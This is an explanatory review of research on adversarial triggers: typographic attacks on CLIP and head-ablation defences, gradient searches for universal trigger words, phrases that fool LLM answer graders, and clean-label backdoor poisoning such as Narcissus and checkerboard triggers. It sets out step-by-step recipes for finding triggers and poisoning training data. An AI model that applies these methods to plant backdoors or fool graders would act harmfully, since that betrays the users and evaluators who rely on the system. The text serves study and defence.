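Removing a patch is an intervention, so it can show that the patch supported the answer in that picture, but not that the object would work as a trigger elsewhere. A hockey player may support the answer "puck" on an ice rink and have no effect in a kitchen. Testing this would require pasting the player into other pictures, which Kang and colleagues did not do.

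### Why a written word can override an object

With CLIP, the accompanying object can be the name of the class. As Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers of the same length. Training on pictures and their descriptions raises the similarity of matching pairs,

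similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

where u comes from the image and v from the text. To classify a picture, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and chooses the sentence with the highest similarity. The similarities thus take the place of logits.

A picture's description may repeat a word visible on a sign or package in it, so responding to writing helps CLIP match pictures with descriptions. But this also means that the word "goose" on a photograph of a cat moves the image's features towards those of the text "a photo of a goose", because CLIP compares the text with a single set of features that combines what the picture shows with what is written on it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) demonstrated this typographic attack.

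In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of CLIP on three collections of pictures with misleading words on sticky notes: RTA-100 (1,000 pictures), Disentangling (180) and PAINT (110). The models answered with the written word for 31% to 53% of the pictures. The largest model did so more often than the smallest on all three collections. Many computed patches have higher success rates, but an attacker using written labels needs only a pen and no access to the model.

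### Where the written word enters

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the route of the written word through CLIP's image encoder. The encoder is a vision transformer, which processes the patches together with one extra list of numbers, the class token, and uses the final class token as its output. In each layer, several attention heads copy information into this token. A head assigns a weight A(t) to every patch and to the class token itself, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds

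Σ A(t) × v(t), summed over all patches and the class token

to the class token, where v(t) is the information the head extracts from position t.

The researchers wrote wrong class names on ImageNet photographs. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. The increases came from the attention heads, and the other components of each layer tended to lower both accuracies.

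This evidence is correlational, since a probe detects information whether or not CLIP's answer depends on it. In the next measurement, also correlational, Hufe and colleagues used 10,000 photographs with added text to calculate the share of each head's attention to patches that fell on writing. In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after these heads.

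The text was always at the bottom of the picture, so a head that favours the bottom regardless of content would also score highly. The top-scoring head passed a further check, giving more weight to the patches when a picture contained writing. Among the unaltered photographs, it did so for those with watermarks or copyright tags.

### What switching the heads off gains and costs

In the first of two interventions to test whether these heads affect the answer, Hufe and colleagues fixed the weight that each selected head gives to the class token at α and scaled its weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. At α = 1, the head copies nothing from the picture. The attack weakened when they raised α and strengthened when they lowered it, so these heads do carry the written word to the output.

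The second intervention set a head's whole contribution to the class token to zero. The researchers tested the heads from the highest score down and left a head switched off if this raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row failed to help. They switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

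Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points. Some gain was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the heads by their effect on such pictures. Accuracy on the pictures with sticky notes, which are a better test, rose by 9 to 31 points. The recovery was incomplete. ViT-L, for example, classified 79.8% of clean pictures correctly. On pictures with misleading words, it scored 51.9% before the change and 72.2% after it.

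Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by no more than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. The altered models lost far more accuracy in reading, dropping between 8 and 30 points on a test of recognising printed words. The attack therefore depends on heads that CLIP needs for reading.

Hufe and colleagues got better results with a much simpler defence. They used a separate program to find writing and blurred it before CLIP received the picture. This beat switching off heads on all five models, by 79.6% to 68.8% where the gap was largest, and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. But it has to run on every picture, whereas switching off heads adds no work once it is done. That could matter to users of specialised models built on CLIP. In one that diagnoses skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%,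 and switching off heads raised it back to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without labels

Where a head directs its attention does not determine what it copies. The July 2026 method of Liu and colleagues takes both into account. It picks random directions in the space of a head's outputs and measures how much of each direction every patch supplies. If V(j) is the amount in patch j and F is the average over all positions, weighted by attention, the influence of patch j is

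A(j) × (V(j) − F)

Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a patch with writing, where V is 2, and a patch of fur, where V is 0. F is then 1, so the writing has an influence of 0.5 and the fur has an influence of −0.5. The method scores a head by how much of the positive influence comes from writing, averaged over many directions and pictures. It selects heads that score well above the others in their layer and sets α to 1 in them. Finding these heads requires no training and takes 1,280 pictures and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

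In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), the same group, replaced the random directions with learned ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head, which rewrites the head's output as a few active features out of many. Besides the text score, they used a second score that needs no added writing and measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. A feature for ducks responds to similar pictures, but a feature for certain letters responds to pictures with little else in common, so a low score suggests a text-reading head.

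The table gives average accuracy over the five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui, learns an extra token to place before each class name.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify, original results | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
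| Random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Dictionary, similarity score (November) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Dictionary, text score (November) | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Dictionary, text score, only when needed (November) | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The trained dictionaries have no clear advantage over random directions, which did better on two of the three attacked collections. The comparison is loose, because undefended models average 51.3% on Disentangling in the July paper and 45.6% in the November one. PAINT also has just 110 pictures, so a single picture changes the score by almost a percentage point.

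The last row comes from a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. Using the similarity score, this reduced the largest model's loss of clean accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.4.

Liu and colleagues describe their text score as causal, but it is a gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change in attention. They also show that the two scores tend to select the same heads in late layers, which is a correlation. The intervention is again the stronger evidence, because stopping the selected heads from copying from the patches raises accuracy on attacked pictures.

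### Suppressing features instead of heads

Joseph and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, on the last layer of a smaller CLIP model. They selected features that were more active on pictures with added words, together with features pointing in similar directions, and set them to zero. Switching off these 495 of 49,152 features lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, but raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. As with the heads, the features were selected by correlation, but the gains were measured by intervening on them. The figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the model is different.

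The same technique helped much less with backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. CLIP had to tell water birds from land birds, and in the worst combination of bird and background it was right only 22.4% of the time. Switching off background features raised this to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers allowed accuracy on the other combinations to fall by up to four points. It may be harder to separate background features from those that identify the bird than to separate writing from the object beside it.

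### Models that answer questions about pictures

Larger systems that answer questions about pictures often use an image encoder similar to CLIP's, but they pass the features of all the patches to a language model. Hufe and colleagues warn that text in the image can then affect the answer without going through the class token. In their July paper, Liu and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Because these models often have no class token, they located text-reading heads by their effect on the first patch and set the heads' outputs to zero for every patch.

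On multiple-choice questions about pictures containing misleading words, average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, from starting levels between 44% and 70%. Either the first patch does not reliably identify the relevant heads, or information about the writing also reaches the output by other routes. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

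## Trigger words in text classifiers

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest possible change is to swap, add or remove one token. An attacker cannot alter a word by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of a pixel. The closest equivalent of a universal perturbation is a short sequence of words that an attacker puts in front of any input.

The first layer of the network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of continuous values learned during training. An attacker can therefore calculate how a small change in an embedding would affect a logit, even though few such changes produce another word's embedding.

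### Searching for words with the gradient

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used these derivatives to search for triggers. As with a targeted universal perturbation, the aim is the lowest average loss towards the target class, but the unknown is a list of words. The search works as follows:

1. Choose the number of words and begin with placeholders, such as "the the the".
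2. Put the current trigger in front of a batch of texts and compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding.
3. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if any other word in the vocabulary stood there.
4. Run the model with the most promising words and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

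The estimate in the third step is

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

where e is the embedding of the current word, e′ that of the candidate, and g the gradient. Take invented embeddings of only two numbers, with e = (0.1, 0.2) and g = (0.5, −1.0). A candidate at (−0.3, 0.9) gives an estimate of −0.9, and one at (0.6, 0.4) gives +0.05, so the search prefers the first. This takes one short multiplication per word, which makes it cheap to rank the whole vocabulary. But the estimate assumes that the loss follows a straight line from one word to the other, and a swap is a large step. Wallace and colleagues got much better triggers when they tried several candidates in the model instead of trusting the top-ranked one.

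### Sentiment

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a small network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words with an obvious sentiment, such as "amazing", from the search because their effect would be unsurprising. The search for a negative trigger returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. With only two classes, every error lands in the target class, so the attack success rate was 70.9%, including the 13.8% of positive reviews that the network misclassified without the trigger. The positive trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

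*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small project, reran the search with sentiment words allowed and compared the result with simpler ways of choosing three words.

| Trigger | How the words were chosen | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.0% |
| "bad bad bad" | By hand | 37.8% |
| "bad, much, characters" | Frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
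| "pointless sooooo lifeless" | Best of randomly drawn words | 11.3% |
| "sucks lifeless lifeless" | Gradient search | 8.6% |

The gradient search is only slightly better than random selection here. A person might also read a favourable sentence that begins with "sucks lifeless lifeless" as a negative or mixed review, so the network's answer is not clearly wrong. "Zoning tapping fiennes" has a weaker effect, but it is better evidence of a flaw because it expresses no opinion.

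### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues took pairs from SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. The table shows how one network classified pairs whose correct label was entailment.

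| Word added | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| "nobody" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| "never" | 1.1% | 3.0% | 95.9% |
| "championship" | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

"Nobody" and "never" are negations, so a person might also hesitate over a sentence altered with them. "Championship" gives less reason to hesitate because it doesn't negate anything. Adding either "nobody" or "championship" also reduced a third network's accuracy on these pairs to below 1%, although Wallace and colleagues had not used that network to search for trigger words.

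Trigger words were much less effective on pairs labelled contradiction. The most effective, "joyously", lowered the third network's accuracy on these pairs from 85.17% to 60.67%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on shared words to predict entailment. A fixed word cannot increase the overlap with every premise, so a classifier can be very sensitive to overlap even if no trigger word exploits it.

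### Words tied to one label

The explanation for "nobody" begins with how people wrote the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) explain in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that crowd workers received a premise, usually a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The workers took shortcuts, often contradicting a caption by negating it or by writing that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Cats were also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

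Gururangan and colleagues measured the association between a word and a label by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of examples that contain the word and carry the label. The denominator is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. PMI is zero when they are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance.

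Suppose, using invented counts, that a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and that "asleep" occurs in 300 hypotheses, 270 of them contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 0.009, p(word) is 0.01 and p(label) is 1/3. The ratio of p(word, label) to p(word)p(label) is 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.99. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would have a ratio of 3 and rank higher on much weaker evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label. If the other 30 uses of "asleep" are divided evenly between the other two labels, its PMI falls to 0.62, while the rare word's PMI falls to 0.02.

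Wallace and colleagues ranked all SNLI words in this way. The ten trigger words they list for contradiction all lie above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" at the top. Eight of the ten for neutral lie above the 98th. The words for entailment, which triggers seldom made the model predict, rank less consistently high, and "conspicuous" is only at the 22nd percentile.

High pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and the contradiction label in the training data can also identify triggers, without any search. Three words chosen this way, "no", "tv" and "naked", lowered one network's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. An attacker with the training data may therefore not need the model, because word counts alone can reveal a trigger.

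Word counts are less informative in other tasks. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a network that answers questions by selecting words from a paragraph. For "where" questions, the trigger they found by search made the network answer "new york" 46.7% of the time. Their best trigger built from words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) did so 19.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 16.9% they got by inserting "new york" alone.

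### Creating the association

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To associate actors' names with these classes, they inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones, and left the labels correct. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

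Replacing the original names in positive test reviews with the actor from the negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%. On negative test reviews, using the actor from the positive reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label. Accuracy still fell by four points even when a name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of its uses were under one label.

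Eshuijs and colleagues then investigated how the name affects the answer. In the last layers, a few attention heads attended strongly to the name and pushed the output towards its label. To test this, the researchers ran reviews with a random name but copied in the activations that the negative actor's name produced along one path, from an early layer through these heads to the output. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained the actor's name. The path therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect.

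### Correlations that a model does not use

Many patterns in a data set correlate with a label, but a model may not use all of them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated procedure for finding which ones a given model relies on. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false. The procedure then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, these tests reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

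GPT-4o then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. Finally, the classifier reads both versions, and the effect is

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

averaged over the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used if its removal lowers the label's probability by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, small language models from 2018 and 2019. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. The average changes are evidently BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below three points for the features that only BERT used.

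| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
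| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

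A correlation in the data does not by itself create a trigger. The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that neither model is counted as using, but this is weak evidence because only 27 edited pairs were available and BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was too uncertain to count. The fourth row from the bottom and the two below it are better evidence. In those rows only BERT responded, although BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same examples and tested on the same edited pairs. For "no" or "none" after a premise with "there" or "is", RoBERTa showed almost no effect over 78 pairs. This is a little odd, because RoBERTa did respond to negation in general, which includes "no" and "none".

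The effect sizes are less certain. An edit that removes shared words also changes much else in the sentence, and the procedure often removes several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each figure as an upper bound. In their check of 50 edited inference pairs, five no longer clearly had the original answer. If a model rightly lowered its probability from 90% to 10% on a tenth of the pairs, the average probability would fall by eight points even if the model used no shortcut. Changed answers cannot easily explain the features that only BERT used, since RoBERTa would have reacted to those changes too.

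Removing a feature is a different test from adding a trigger. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT used none of the 13 sentiment patterns they could test on film reviews, with average changes below one point. Their edits replaced words like "terrible" but kept the opinion, so the rest of the review still supported the same answer. Wallace and colleagues instead added words that supported the opposite answer.

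### Large language models as classifiers

There is little evidence on whether fixed trigger words work as well on large language models used as classifiers. The closest studies test related weaknesses, mostly on models from 2023 to 2025.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with up to about 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion, to classify text. Their main attack uses gradients to find ten tokens to append to an input. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were not reliably harder to fool either. They fitted the tokens to each input separately, which is easier than finding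 one sequence that works on all inputs, so a fixed trigger would probably succeed less often.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that fixed phrases can fool language models that grade answers. The models read a question, a reference answer and a reply, and decide whether the reply is correct. The researchers replaced the reply with a phrase that contained no answer, such as "Thought process:". On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted this phrase 90.9% of the time, GPT-4o 21.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 2.6%. Claude's rate depended heavily on the material, and it accepted a reply consisting only of a colon for 53.6% of harder mathematics problems.

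The phrase replaces the reply instead of being added to it, so there is no wrong answer for it to outweigh. The error also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the reference answer and the empty phrase, its average false acceptance rate on the arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

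## Poisoning training data with a trigger that resembles the target class

Eshuijs and colleagues gave GPT-2 a trigger by adding an actor's name to film reviews and leaving the labels correct. This kind of clean-label poisoning usually fails on photographs if the attacker picks an arbitrary pattern. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) altered 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The attack success rate was 88.12% when they put a small patch on images from other classes and changed the labels to the target class, but 2.60% when they put the patch on images that already belonged to the target class. The rates were 77.99% and 1.40% when they blended a faint picture into the images instead.

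### Why the model ignores an arbitrary pattern

If an attacker adds a trigger pattern to an image of a horse and labels it "dog", only the pattern distinguishes it from the horses labelled "horse", so the model has to learn the pattern or memorise the image. An image of a dog labelled "dog" already contains a muzzle, fur and many weaker cues that also occur in thousands of unaltered dog images, so the model can fit the label without learning the pattern.

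The cross-entropy loss shows how much this matters. In the last layer, a training step strengthens the connection between a feature and the logit of the labelled class in proportion to

(1 − p(label)) × value of the feature

where p(label) is the probability that the model currently gives to the label. Suppose a partly trained model gives "dog" a probability of 98% for the altered dog and 1% for the altered horse. The first factor is 0.02 for the dog and 0.99 for the horse, so the horse strengthens the pattern's connection to "dog" about 50 times as much. This may be why the actor's name worked in text. GPT-2 misclassified many reviews even without it, so the rest of the review often left room for the name to lower the loss.

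False labels also force the model to rely heavily on the pattern. To classify the altered horse as a dog, the model must give the pattern more weight than all the evidence for a horse. Correct labels never require this, so a model trained on them can learn the pattern as weak evidence for "dog" and still recognise every horse that carries it.

An attacker can make up for a trigger that doesn't resemble the target class by altering more training images. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, attacks with arbitrary patterns had a success rate above 90% when 70% of the target class's training images carried the pattern. At that level, accuracy on ordinary images of the class fell from 94% to about 85%, presumably because the model had come to rely on the pattern to recognise the class.

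### Making the real features harder to learn

Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) proposed an earlier remedy in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They argued that a model will probably ignore the trigger if it can classify the poisoned images from their main features. They therefore altered images of the target class to make those features less useful, and then added an arbitrary trigger. They altered the images either by using an image generator to blend each one partly into another or by adding an adversarial perturbation. If the alteration lowers the probability of the correct label from 98% to 30%, the factor in the formula above rises from 0.02 to 0.7.

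With perturbations on 75 images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack had a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Without perturbations, clean-label poisoning was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Larger perturbations worked better but made the labels less plausible to a person, which limits how far an attacker can weaken the real features. The attacker also needs images from other classes to compute the perturbations.

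### A pattern that points into the class

Zeng and colleagues changed the trigger and left the real features unaltered. Their example is a face-recognition system trained on photographs from many users, where a malicious user controls only their own photographs and may not know who else is in the data. This attacker has images of one class and some public images from a similar task, such as other people's faces. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the public images and adapts it to the target class.

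The attacker then runs the same search on the surrogate as for a targeted universal perturbation, but only on images of the target class. The surrogate already classifies most of these images correctly, so the pattern only has to raise the surrogate's confidence in them, not move them across a decision boundary. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as pointing towards the inside of the class. The attacker adds it to a few images of the class and leaves their labels unchanged.

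The table compares success rates for ResNet-18 models. PubFig contains photographs of 83 people, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Trigger and labels | CIFAR-10, 25 of 50,000 images altered | PubFig, 3 of 12,454 | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Faint overlay, false labels | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
| Patch, correct labels | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
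| Faint overlay, correct labels | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Turner and colleagues' method, correct labels | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Narcissus, correct labels | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

Narcissus lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 0.4 percentage points on each data set. Zeng and colleagues suggest that three images were enough on PubFig because faces vary less than objects, which makes it easier to find a pattern that indicates only one class. PubFig's larger pictures also gave them more pixels to work with.

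These rates depend on a stronger trigger at test time. The pattern changed training images by at most 16 steps on the 256-level scale, but Zeng and colleagues tripled it to 48 steps on test images. If a model has learned to add 2 to the target logit for the faint pattern, and its response is roughly linear, the tripled pattern adds 6, which is enough to overturn another class's lead of 5. Zeng and colleagues argue that people inspect training data more carefully than the inputs to a running system, so an attacker can use a more visible trigger at test time. The stronger trigger does not bias the comparison in favour of Narcissus, because the trigger in Turner and colleagues' method could use the full range of pixel values at test time.

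### Why the pattern works on other models

Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0) as surrogate and victim, with success rates from 82.05% to 100%. They attribute this to the direction of the pattern. Two models may draw the boundary between dogs and cats in different places, but both have to put the dog images on the same side, so moving further into the region where dog images lie should raise the "dog" logit in both. Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers. GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, was the best surrogate for every victim. This fits the explanation, because a more accurate classifier should give a better estimate of where the class lies.

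But poisoning makes transfer easier for another reason. The victim trains on the trigger, so the trigger only has to be something the victim can learn, whereas a universal perturbation has to match features that an untouched network has already learned. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations seldom moved images into the same class on another network. Training on the trigger seems to help a good deal, since in Zeng and colleagues' work a surrogate trained only on the public images, which did not include the target class, still produced a trigger with a success rate of 85.88%.

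### Does an unpoisoned model respond?

A trigger computed this way might work without any poisoning, as Tao and colleagues' faint natural triggers did. To measure how much poisoning contributes to the response, one has to apply the trigger at the strength used in the attack to a model trained on clean data.

Zeng and colleagues give a rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model but don't say which trigger they applied, if any. The model misclassified 4.41% of ordinary test images, which would put 0.49% in each of the nine wrong classes if the errors were spread evenly. The reported rate is therefore about what one would expect with no trigger, and it does not show how the model responds to the Narcissus pattern.

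*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question with a retest that limited the Narcissus pattern to 10 steps and added it to 20 CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data assigned only 0.53% of test images to the target class, or 0.97% with the pattern at 15 steps. An unpoisoned model is unlikely to respond more strongly than that. The retest did not cover the 48 steps behind the original 97.36%, so an unpoisoned model's response could still account for some of that figure.

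The retest also raises doubts about how reliably the attack works. Zeng and colleagues reported a success rate of about 31% when they limited the training pattern to 2 steps, so the retest's tighter limit cannot easily explain a rate below 1%. Yang and colleagues measured 50.1% with 500 altered images and the published settings. But Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) got 39.1% from Narcissus in *The Eminence in Shadow* when they altered only five images, or 0.01% of the training set. The attack seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up that these comparisons do not isolate.

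### Separate triggers for every class

An attacker may want to choose the target class at test time, which requires a different trigger for each class. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FFCBA*, extended Narcissus to several targets and got an average success rate of only 11.13%. They attribute this to noise patterns that look too similar from one class to the next. In their view, a set of clean-label triggers needs four properties:

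- The model must learn the trigger even though the image's real features already support the label.
- Triggers for the same class must produce similar features.
- Triggers for different classes must produce clearly different features.
- Each trigger should share features with its target class, so that ordinary images of the class also strengthen the model's response to it.

Yin and colleagues train a network that takes an image and a class and returns a faint trigger pattern. In one version, they first mix fine detail from another photograph into the image, which makes it harder for a surrogate model to recognise. The network then learns to produce a pattern that brings the image's features back to the centre of its own class, so the pattern has to provide stronger evidence for the class than the image's remaining features do. In a second version, the network learns to move images from other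 classes into the target class, and the resulting triggers transfer better to unfamiliar models.

The fourth property explains how resemblance could reduce the number of images an attacker needs to alter. The network sees an arbitrary pattern only in the poisoned images, but every dog image in the training set partly reinforces a pattern that shares features with dogs. The other three properties do not depend on resemblance, since ten unrelated patterns could also be easy to learn, consistent and distinct.

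### A trigger between the classes

Feng and colleagues compute a trigger without choosing a target class. Their search minimises

average over pairs of images: distance between features(xᵢ with the trigger) and features(xⱼ with the trigger)

The images come from all classes, so the pattern has to make the surrogate represent a horse, a car and a dog similarly. Feng and colleagues argue that this shared representation will lie between the classes, where there are few ordinary images, so a small number of training examples can move the boundary a long way. The attacker then adds the pattern to a few images with the target label, and the model learns to assign the whole region to that class.

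With five altered CIFAR-10 images, all correctly labeled, the attack succeeded 94.3% to 100% of the time on three convolutional networks and 88.1% to 97.3% of the time on three transformers. On Tiny-ImageNet, with ten of 100,000 images altered, the convolutional networks lost 2.7 to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, a surprisingly large drop for so few altered images.

Feng and colleagues also prove that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of altered images grows. The proof assumes that each altered image, on average, moves the boundary in the attacker's favour, so it shows how quickly a working attack improves, not that the attack will work. They also assume without proof that the common point is balanced between the classes. Ye and colleagues' universal perturbations give some reason to doubt this, since they often favoured a single class without being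 aimed at one. Feng and colleagues' main comparisons do not include an unpoisoned model, which would show whether the trigger already favours one class and whether that class is the target.

### A fixed pattern with no class information

Yang and colleagues tested a trigger that could resemble the target class only by chance. The trigger is a checkerboard pattern that makes alternating pixels slightly lighter and slightly darker. They derived it from a general property of photographs, without using any images or training a surrogate model.

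They looked for a pattern δ that would stand out from natural variation, which they measure by

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is a table showing how pixel values vary together across natural images. Take a picture of two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Brightening both by one unit gives a score of 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount gives 20, because neighbouring pixels in photographs seldom differ that much. Yang and colleagues assume that every pixel tends to be similar to the pixels above, below and beside it. Under this assumption, the highest-scoring brightness pattern is the one in which every pixel differs from all four neighbours, a checkerboard.

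Altering 20 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 10 steps, gave a success rate of 95.72% on a ResNet-18 without strengthening the trigger at test time. Altering just one image gave 74.41%. An unpoisoned model assigned 5.20% of images with the same trigger to the target class. That is several times what ordinary errors would produce, so the checkerboard has a slight natural effect, but poisoning clearly creates most of the response. On the three other data sets, unpoisoned models assigned less than 0.1% of images with the trigger to the target class, compared with 83.76% to 100% after poisoning.

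They then compared the checkerboard with other patterns under the same conditions:

| Pattern added to 20 CIFAR-10 images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Pattern calculated from the training images, colours free to vary | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
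| Pattern calculated from the training images, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

These results show that a clean-label trigger does not need to resemble its target class. The same checkerboard worked with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, with success rates between 90.35% and 96.78%, and one pattern can hardly resemble all ten. But random noise failed, so not every pattern works. The trigger has to be a pattern the network learns easily, even when the image contains other evidence for the label.

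How much a pattern stands out statistically does not fully predict how well a network will learn it. A pattern free to vary in colour should score at least as high on the measure as one restricted to brightness, yet it did far worse. Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, horizontal and vertical stripes score the same on a square image, but their success rates differ by more than 25 percentage points. The type of network also matters. A small vision transformer trained from scratch learned the checkerboard much less well, with a success rate of 35.77% from 20 altered images and 53.58% from 100.

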